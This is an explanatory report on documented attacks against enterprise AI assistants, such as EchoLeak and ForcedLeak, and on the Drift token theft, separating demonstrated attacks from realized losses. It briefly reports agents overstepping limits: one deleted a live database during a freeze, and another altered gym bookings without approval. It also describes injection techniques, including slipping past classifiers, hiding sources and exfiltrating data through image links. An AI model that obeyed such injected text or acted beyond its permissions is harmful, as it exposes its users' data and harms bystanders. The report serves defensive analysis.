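# Losses from documented compromises of enterprise AI assistants and agents

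## Assistants, agents, compromises and losses

Enterprise AI assistants and agents are programs that give a large language model (LLM) access to an organisation's data and tools. An LLM generates text by predicting what comes next. Some of these programs answer questions from the organisation's mail and files, while others write code, run commands, send messages or make payments. Because they read text that outsiders wrote and act with an employee's access, an outsider who controls some of that text can sometimes control the program. Since 2024, security researchers have shown this on many products, and attackers have done it to real organisations. Only some of the resulting reports record a loss. Sorting them requires knowing what these programs can reach and what counts as a compromise and as a loss.

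### What the programs can reach

An enterprise assistant, such as the typical Microsoft 365 Copilot, answers from an organisation's own mail, files and records. According to Microsoft's 2026 application card, when an employee types a request, Copilot searches the organisation's data through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to what the organisation keeps in Microsoft 365, and adds what it finds to the request. It sends the combined text to the model. Copilot then runs security and privacy checks on the answer, and may fetch more data, before showing it to the employee. Copilot can open only what the employee is already allowed to open.

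That rule limits what the assistant reads, but it doesn't exclude content based on who wrote it. An email from a stranger is in the same mailbox as the board minutes, and a single request can bring both into the model's input.

Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft offers within the same product, can also act for an employee. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, it can send email, schedule meetings, post in the Teams chat service and use websites where the employee is already signed in. It asks for approval before a sensitive action, and the employee can approve once or turn off approval requests for similar actions in that conversation. Cowork cannot delete files in the company's cloud storage, but it can change them. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) lists editing documents and spreadsheets among its uses.

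An assistant with these powers is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses tools to call and acts on the results. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, describes agents in similar terms, with people setting the goals, constraints and permissions and the agent carrying out actions over time instead of only giving advice. The distinction matters when investigating a failure. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to ask what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. They point out that one input and one output may explain a failure in an ordinary AI system, whereas an agent's failure unfolds over many model steps, tool calls and reads from memory.

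Coding agents usually have the broadest access. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files, runs commands on the developer's computer, fetches material from the web and connects to MCP servers, which provide tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. In manual mode, it needs the developer's approval before it changes anything. In auto mode, the usual starting mode, a second model reviews the actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Anthropic states in its documentation that an approved command can write anywhere the developer's own account can, unless the developer turns on operating-system restrictions. Anthropic also does not audit the security of the MCP servers that customers connect. In practice, an unrestricted coding agent can therefore reach whatever its developer can, including source code, stored passwords and any live system that those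 passwords open.

### Compromises, flaws, mistakes and attackers' own AI

A compromise is an event in which an outsider makes an assistant or agent, or the access it holds, serve the outsider's purposes. In a supply-chain attack, one of several methods, the attacker gets in through a package, extension, skill or service that the victim trusted. In prompt injection, the method specific to language models, the attacker writes text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction.

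In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. Security people call this kind of injection indirect because the candidate never accessed the recruiter's system. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe an email version, in which a phishing message causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

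Developers can prevent older injection attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. They pass the site's own commands and the contents of the form to the database separately, so the database can never run the contents. This separation isn't possible with an LLM, which receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all of it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

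If that is right, the most damage an attacker could do is whatever direct access to the tools would allow. David C also cites a rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under that rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have almost no privileges, which is hard to reconcile with a product sold on its ability to read email and act on it.

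A software flaw is a weakness in a product, whether or not anybody exploits it. Public catalogues give known flaws CVE numbers so that vendors and customers can track and repair them. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE number, which means that an attack was possible but does not establish that anyone carried one out. Some compromises also happen without any part malfunctioning. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that software seldom fails the way a valve does. More often it does exactly what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. For example, an assistant that fetches a relevant email, follows the text and sends a message is doing what its developers built it to do at each step.

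Agents also cause harm without being manipulated. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency attributed the episode to goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. An incident with no attacker can cost its victim as much as an attack, but it requires different remedies and investigators need different information. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders.

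In the third case, attackers use AI of their own, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. Many headlines about "AI attacks" concern this case. A criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails has not compromised the victim's assistant, and the victim may not have one. If the criminal's model then tricks the victim's coding agent into handing over files, that is a compromise, because the victim's own agent is now acting for someone else.

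### From weakness to loss

The weakness of an AI assistant that reads email is that its model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. A stranger can attack the assistant by sending an email written to exploit this weakness. The email counts as an attack even if it achieves nothing, because the international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues adopt defines an attack as an *attempt* to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. If the email works, the system enters a hazardous state, in which the assistant can see confidential records and is following an outsider's directions. The loss occurs when the outsider obtains the records. A filter, a refused approval or a blocked connection can stop the sequence at any stage, so evidence that one stage occurred does not prove that the next one did.

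"Hazard" and "loss" are terms from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how whole systems, including the people in them, cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Its example is a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. The engineers can control the release, but whether anyone dies also depends on things they cannot control, such as the wind and the distance to the nearest town. A firm that runs an agent is in a similar position because it cannot control attackers.

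An agent that reads outside text while holding credentials for a live system is in a hazardous state even before an attacker supplies the conditions that lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas limit hazards to states that designers want to prevent. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flight isn't a hazard under this definition because flying is the aircraft's purpose. Reading outside text is likewise the purpose of a mail assistant, so it isn't a hazard by itself. Reading it while holding credentials for the customer database is a hazard for most firms, because they don't need the assistant to do both.

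A loss, in the same handbook, involves something of value to stakeholders, and covers anything that they find unacceptable. Stakeholders include customers and suppliers as well as the firm that installed the agent. For compromises of assistants and agents, five kinds of loss cover the ground:

- Confidential data disclosed: records, messages or source code reach someone not entitled to them. Security people call the transfer out of the organisation exfiltration.
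- Data or software destroyed or corrupted, which includes silent changes as well as deletions.
- Money transferred to a party that should not have it, in ordinary currency or in cryptocurrency.
- Work interrupted, because staff or customers cannot use a system they depend on.
- Outside parties harmed: people or firms that never chose to use the agent bear the consequence, as the gym customer did.

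One event can cause several of these at once.

The list deliberately omits stolen credentials, because a password or an access token matters for what it opens. If a thief uses one to copy a database, the loss is the copied data, and counting the theft of the credential as well would enter one event twice. If the owner cancels it before anyone uses it, the owner has lost only some hours of work. The *STPA Handbook* similarly warns against writing causes into a list of losses. A password is itself confidential data, but credential theft is such a common step that counting it as disclosure would hide the difference between gaining access to files and taking them. Pustozerova and colleagues report from earlier studies that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to elaborate attacks on the model itself. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and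 an injection in plain English takes little effort to write, so the preference may not last.

The costs of responding to an event, of lawsuits and fines, and of a damaged reputation are real but secondary. Not everyone separates them from other losses, and the handbook includes reputation among its examples of losses. But these costs depend on much besides the compromise, such as the country's laws, press attention and the caution of the firm's lawyers. They can also arise when nothing else was lost. For example, a firm that reads about a researcher's demonstration and spends a week checking its logs has response costs even though no attack reached it.

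### Demonstrated attacks and realized losses

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, opens with two events from the summer of 2025. In July, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. In June, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data. Although the title of a paper on EchoLeak includes the words "real-world exploit", the registry lists the event as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer.

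That decision follows a strict rule, which is the right one for measuring losses. A loss counts as realized only if a source documents that it happened to a real party. A demonstrated attack works on a real product but has no documented loss to a real party. The attacker's identity does not determine which category applies. Kumar and colleagues note that a criminal's attempt can fail and that a researcher's controlled test on a live system can hurt a bystander. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems, grades its techniques on a related scale.

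Demonstrations deserve attention from anyone choosing a product because they show that an attack route exists, but they do not show how often attackers use it or what victims lose. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the academic literature on the security of AI and agents is extensive, while relatively few operational incidents have been documented.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its own distinction between AI incidents and AI hazards, which many incident databases refer to. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment.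 Harm to property includes financial harm and harm to an organisation's reputation. An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that *could plausibly* lead to such harm, including a near miss.

So the word "hazard" has two meanings in this field. For the OECD it is mainly an event that stopped short of harm. In systems safety it is a state of the system, which may last for months before anything happens. The OECD's "incident" is also much wider than a compromise with a loss, because it takes in accidents and deliberate misuse of any AI system. Five invented events show how the categories cross:

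| Event | Compromise of the victim's assistant or agent? | Realized loss? | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers make an assistant send out a file they planted in their own test account | Yes, in a test | No | Hazard |
| A stranger's email makes an assistant send out customer records | Yes | Yes | Incident |
| An agent deletes a live database while doing its task | No | Yes | Incident |
| An agent starts to delete the database and a colleague stops it in time | No | No | Hazard (near miss) |
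| A criminal's own model writes a false invoice and a clerk pays it | No | Yes | Incident |

### An invented firm

Dunmore Pumps, an invented firm of 300 people, sells and services industrial pumps. Its office staff use an assistant that reads their email and the firm's shared files, including contracts, price lists and service records for customers' plants. The assistant can send email and use websites where the employee is signed in, including the bank's website for the accounts department. Dunmore welcomes email from strangers, who write to sales and accounts all day.

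Six developers look after the website where dealers order spare parts. Their coding agent reads bug reports, which any dealer can file, and installs free software packages from the internet. It also holds credentials for the live order database. A developer gave it these one weekend so it could move some tables, and nobody revoked them.

The assistant and the coding agent put different things at risk. An outsider might use the assistant to obtain contracts and service records, or to get a payment sent through the accounts department's browser. The assistant cannot delete files in the company's cloud storage, so an attack through it is unlikely to cause wholesale destruction. The coding agent could disclose, alter or wipe the order database. If the database were wiped, dealers could not order, and a water company waiting for a part would bear some of the loss. An attacker could cause this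 with a bug report or a malicious package, and the agent could also do it by mistake, using the same credentials.

In May 2026, CISA, the United States' civilian cyber security agency, and its partners in four other countries advised organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems (CISA, 2026). Dunmore's coding agent has had that kind of access since the weekend job.

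## Attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products

Most public knowledge about hijacked assistants comes from security researchers. They typically attack a product from accounts they control, report the weakness privately and publish once the vendor has fixed it. EchoLeak is the best documented case. Its finders, Microsoft and two academics have written about it, and it has a CVE record. These sources cover the attack from the first email to the fix, and what is known about its use.

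### EchoLeak from email to repair

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a weakness called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before finding it (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025).

The attack began with an email that needed only text, with no attachment or malware. Copilot would accept it from any sender, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Microsoft already ran a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, but the researchers worded their email so that the classifier let it through.

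The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. If the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it along with the organisation's own material. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an email that mentions employee onboarding, which Copilot would retrieve when somebody asked about onboarding. The researchers covered several subjects in one email to make retrieval more likely.

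Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. The term is accurate but easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues point out that retrieval happened during a conversation the user had started. An employee who never used Copilot was therefore not at risk from the attack. Goldman's article makes the attack sound more automatic than it was by describing Copilot as scanning mail in the background.

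Once the model had read the email, the attacker could reach anything else in its context, meaning all the text the model was processing at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph (which could come from the mailbox, stored files, internal sites or Teams chats), and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The email instructed the model to choose the most sensitive item. One successful email would therefore have disclosed something from one conversation, and an attacker who wanted a particular contract would have had to wait for the employee to ask about a related subject.

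Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen text. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the text out in the request. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved domains. The filter had gaps, and a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list relayed the request to the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

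Aim Labs reported the weakness in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the weakness publicly on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair, and said it took that long partly because the flaw was new and it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft.

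Simon Willison (2025), in his post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, called the EchoLeak flaw an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He wrote that the danger appears wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Microsoft's repair closed one way to send data out but left the other two conditions in place.

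### The severity score and the exploitation field

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of how serious a flaw is, regardless of whether anyone suffered a loss. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the CVE record with additions, includes both assessments. They agree that an attacker needs no account, that the attack is simple and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. The scores differ by 1.8 points because only Microsoft judged that the effects could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

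CISA added its own assessment, dated 14 June 2025, with the entries "Exploitation: none", "Automatable: yes" and "Technical Impact: total". In the scheme CISA used, "none" means that there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept, as CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* explains. An analyst may enter it after searching news sites, social media, the vendor's description and vulnerability databases and finding nothing. CERT/CC acknowledges that the analyst may not know about every attack and warns against assuming that public reporting is complete.

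By that definition, CISA could arguably have chosen "public PoC" instead, since Aim had published a detailed account three days earlier. The choice made little practical difference because Microsoft had already fixed the only copy of the system. But CERT/CC's method fits Copilot poorly, because it relies on many organisations that run the same software, watch their own networks and report what they find. The CVE record tags Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft runs it and holds most of the relevant logs. If Microsoft finds nothing, or doesn't look, few others could contradict it.

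Automated forecasts fit even less well. The GCVE copy includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which forecasts the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was about 7 per cent, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier.

### Later findings in Microsoft's Copilot products

In January 2026, the data security company Varonis published *Reprompt*, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, and Copilot treats instructions inside the link as though the victim had typed them. Varonis showed that an attacker could learn, for example, where the victim lived, which files the victim had opened that day and what the victim had discussed with Copilot. Enterprise customers were not at risk.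 According to Windows Central (2026), Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026. Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence of exploitation in the wild.

Reprompt matters to organisations mainly because it would complicate an investigation. The link contained only the first instruction. After a user clicked it, the attacker's server sent Copilot a new instruction in response to each answer. An investigator who recovered the link could therefore tell that an attack had begun, but not what the attacker had taken.

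ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own agents. Capsule Security found that an outsider could type instructions into a form connected to an agent and make the agent send data to the outsider's server, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The data exposed depended on what the agent's builder had connected to it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) dates the flaw's public record to 22 January 2026, and the press reported Capsule's findings in April. Microsoft's entries for the flaw, reproduced in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), list a severity score of 7.5, an official fix and the status "Not Exploited".

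Capsule found a similar weakness, PipeLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Capsule says Salesforce had not assigned a CVE number or issued a public advisory by April 2026. A flaw without a CVE record has no exploitation field, so anyone who relies on those fields will miss it.

In June 2026 Varonis applied the Reprompt method to the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Copilot's search page that made Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and files and send out what it found. The link used a Microsoft address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to stop it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, assigned it a CVE number and rated it critical on its own scale. However, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives CVSS scores of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability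 Database. Varonis advised customers to look for suspicious Copilot search links but did not say whether attackers had used any.

Varonis lists salary information, acquisition plans and login codes among the data an attacker could have obtained. Its walk-through extracted only the title of an email. The list is plausible, because an email title could well contain a login code and Copilot had indexed the other material, but it describes what Copilot could open rather than what the demonstration extracted.

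Further findings followed quickly in 2026:

- In May, Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described a gap in Cowork's approval rules. The agent could email its own user without asking. Images in those messages could carry data out when the user opened them, including links for downloading stored files.
- On 6 August, Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, showed that a malicious document could give an outsider a live channel into a Copilot conversation. The outsider could send a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next.
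- Later that month, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, another Varonis finding. It combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's lasting memory, and Microsoft repaired it on its servers.
- On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three more zero-click routes out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, whose AI laboratory is the former Aim Labs.

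Two days after the ReLeak publication, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported it under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The campaign was a research project, so anyone compiling incidents from headlines would have wrongly recorded an attack with victims.

The repeated findings suggest that Microsoft has been closing individual attack paths while the underlying weakness remains. Writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers at Zenity similarly concluded from their tests of one earlier Copilot Studio fix that Microsoft had mainly adjusted a filter to recognise the particular text they had used. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on Copilot because it is widely used and connected to valuable data, so the evidence doesn't show that it is weaker than its competitors.

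### Slack, Salesforce, GitHub and the browser

Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages, was an early case. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in a company's workspace could post instructions for Slack AI in a public channel. When an employee later asked Slack AI a question, it could follow those instructions and put private material, such as an access key, inside a link. The attacker received the material only if the employee clicked the link. Slack deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Because the attacker needed an account, the danger came mainly from insiders and people with stolen logins.

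ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma Security published in September 2025, required no account. An outsider put instructions in a public form that firms use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked Salesforce's Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions and sent customer records to a web domain. Salesforce had approved the domain, but its registration had lapsed and Noma had bought it for about five dollars. On 8 September Salesforce began to restrict its agents to a list of trusted addresses. Noma also advised customers to search their existing enquiries for suspicious text, which would still be in their databases long after the data was stolen.

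Researchers found two separate weaknesses in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Legit Security published one of them, CamoLeak, in October 2025. The attack used instructions hidden in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. If a developer asked Copilot Chat about the change, Copilot could disclose source code and passwords from the developer's private repositories through GitHub's own image service. GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images in August 2025.

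CVE-2025-53773 could let an attacker delete and alter data as well as copy it. Johann Rehberger was among the researchers who showed that outside text could make the coding agent turn off its own approval requests and then run commands on the developer's computer. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 and did not list it as exploited.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could start built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. These tasks could read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

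Nearly all of these demonstrations exposed data. In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), a prompt injection made an agent reveal card details and book a free trip. A travel company whose live agent did this would lose revenue as well as data, but the demonstration involved no such company.

### Research that exposed real organisations' data

Kumar and colleagues catalogued 285 vendor disclosures and research demonstrations, and in 5 of them the research itself uncovered a loss. Their record AIR-2025-0010 concerns private code that Microsoft's Copilot returned to people who were not entitled to it.

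In February 2025, the security firm Lasso described how Microsoft's Copilot could retrieve data from GitHub repositories that organisations had made private after a period, sometimes brief, of being public. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored copies while the repositories were public. Lasso identified more than 20,000 such repositories belonging to more than 16,000 organisations, and found over 300 tokens, keys and other secrets in them. Microsoft had removed the public links to Bing's copies in December 2024, after Lasso reported the problem to the company, but Lasso found that Copilot could still use the copies.

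This was real data from organisations that had not agreed to any test, but it should be weighed differently from a theft through EchoLeak. Lasso did not hijack anyone's assistant, since anyone could ask Copilot the same questions. The affected organisations did not need to be Copilot users, so declining to deploy it would not have protected them. They had also published the code themselves, even if by mistake, and some outsiders may have copied it before Copilot was involved. Lasso's total measures how much was accessible. It does not show how many repositories a hostile party retrieved through Copilot or what their owners lost as a result.

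### What a demonstration establishes

A successful attack on a shipped product is stronger evidence than a laboratory test on a bare model because it succeeds while the vendor's protections are running. EchoLeak got past the injection classifier, the link filter and the browser's restrictions, and it kept Copilot from citing the email. In early 2025, a customer could not reasonably have counted on any of those protections to stop the attack. According to Ravia, Aim knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented it.

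The attack's likely success rate is less clear. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the test email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often, and Aim did not know the details of Copilot's retrieval system. A real attacker would also have faced mailboxes of different sizes, employees with different habits and the victim's other email filters. Reddy and Gujral assume that the email gets past those filters and that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. Both assumptions are reasonable for a large company, where an attacker can email thousands of people and needs only one of them to ask a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email.

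The value of the data is even harder to judge from a demonstration. Suppose an attacker had sent an EchoLeak email to an invented firm, Dunmore Pumps. The attacker might have obtained contract prices if a salesperson next asked Copilot to compare two customers' contracts, but would have learned only who was away in August if the salesperson asked about the holiday rota. EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 would be the same in either case.

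Researchers usually choose the data in their own tests, and sometimes build the target too. For example, Zenity attacked a replica of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). The same article calls the findings sobering, but expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. Aim and most of the other finders sell security, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate, and Aim's account of EchoLeak recommends its own protective product.

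That incentive is more reason to doubt claims about a flaw's impact than claims that it existed. A vendor that assigns a CVE number and fixes its product has confirmed that the flaw was real, usually against its own commercial interest, but has not endorsed the finder's description of what criminals could have gained. The existence of EchoLeak and SearchLeak is therefore hardly in doubt, but phrases such as "complete compromise" deserve as much scepticism as advertising.

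### How much "no known exploitation" is worth

Gruss said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers with EchoLeak, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft went further in its disclosure and said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft also told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this. Microsoft was able to check for exploitation, but Aim could not see other organisations' traffic and could report only that it knew of no victims.

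A search that finds no sign of exploitation is stronger evidence if it was likely to detect exploitation. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that somebody exploited the flaw, and *d* the probability that the search would detect this if it had happened. Assuming no false alarms, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of exploitation to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With an illustrative *p* of 10 per cent, a thorough search with a *d* of 90 per cent lowers it to about 1 per cent. A search of news reports with a *d* of 10 per cent lowers it only to about 9 per cent, but would produce the same entry in a CVE record.

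For a flaw like EchoLeak, a vendor that wanted a high *d* would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What it would reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The emails and files that Copilot used for each answer, with their senders | Whether a stranger's text was in the model's context | The attacker's email resembles ordinary business mail |
| The full answer, including web addresses that the user never saw | Whether the answer contained data in a form that could leave | The vendor may not keep customers' conversations, or may have promised not to read them |
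| Outgoing requests, with complete addresses | Whether data left, and where it went | Some requests go straight from the user's browser to an outside server |
| All of these for the whole period in which the path was open | Whether the search covered every possible attack | Companies delete detailed logs on a schedule |

A vendor also has to be able to link these records. An outgoing image request and an email about onboarding are each unremarkable alone, but together they are suspicious if the request contains text from a confidential file and the email supplied the address. Reddy and Gujral connect the step in which Copilot hides its source with US federal standards on what audit records should contain and when systems should create them. An assistant that logs only the sources it cites to the user would have omitted the email that supplied the address.

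In the zero-click version of EchoLeak, the stolen data passed through Microsoft's Teams service on its way out. If Microsoft kept logs of that service's requests, it could search them for unfamiliar destinations without reading anyone's conversations. SearchLeak similarly relied on Bing to relay the data. Microsoft could therefore have good evidence for a confident statement about whether attackers had exploited these two flaws. Exploitation of Reprompt would be harder to rule out this way, because the attacker's server supplied most of the instructions and Copilot's first prompt showed little of what followed.

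The period searched is a more serious problem. Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, but the flaw may have been exploitable before then, and Reddy and Gujral note that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. A search that started with Aim's report would miss any theft in the preceding months, and a criminal who had found the flaw independently would have had every reason to keep quiet. Theft can go undetected in any software, but injection makes it harder to detect because the victim sees a normal answer and no malicious program remains on any computer.

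Probably nobody used EchoLeak against a customer. The attack took specialists months to develop, and criminals had easier methods. Microsoft also told Fortune that it had addressed the issue "before our customers were impacted". That supports the same conclusion, but the company did not say which logs it had searched or how far back they went, so customers and other outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give the claim.

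## Attacks on business assistants and their connected accounts that caused losses

Attackers have taken data from companies through AI products since 2025. In the largest cases, they broke into the company that ran the product and copied the OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' systems, without sending the model a malicious instruction. An OAuth token lets one program use an account in another without a password, and anyone who copies it can usually do the same until it expires or someone cancels it. The best documented case is the theft of tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, in August 2025.

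### The theft from Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of customers, deals and support requests. Drift's systems stored the access tokens for those connections.

The break-in began in Salesloft's GitHub account, which held source code, rather than in the chatbot. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, copied code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported in early September that it was not yet known how the intruder had got into the GitHub account.

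From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export records from many companies' Salesforce systems. According to Google's findings in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder queried user details, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the copied data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that the intruder mainly wanted to collect such credentials.

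Salesloft maintains that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) instead describes a vulnerability in the way Drift connected to Salesforce. Salesloft also says the tokens came from Drift's cloud environment, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a weakness. Neither version involves the language model. The intruder stole tokens that existed because of Drift and did not need to chat with it, so better answers from Drift would not have prevented the theft.

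### What the Salesforce records contained

The most detailed account from a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days counting records and checking how much data could be retrieved. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

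The stolen text included customers' contact details and their correspondence with Cloudflare, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support requests, but some include them anyway. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

Cloudflare's actual loss was the disclosed correspondence. Replacing the 104 tokens probably prevented further losses. Cloudflare could not replace the credentials for other companies' services that customers had pasted into support cases, so it told customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared there.

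Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August and notified its affected customers on 2 September.

Salesloft's first public notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without saying that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). It also reassured customers who did not use the Salesforce connection. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised.

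### How many companies lost data

In August 2025 Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Cloudflare wrote that the attack had hit hundreds of organisations. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them. Security Boulevard names the security firms Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and SpyCloud among the victims.

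The largest figures come from the attackers. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports an extortion group's claim that it took 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. The number of companies is close to Google's figure, but that figure had already been public for weeks, so the group could have copied it, and extortionists benefit from appearing to hold a lot of data. Several hundred victims is a reasonable estimate. The record count is supported only by the attackers' claim, and even an accurate count would be a poor measure of harm, since a record may be a job title or a working password.

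### Interrupted work, extortion and Gainsight

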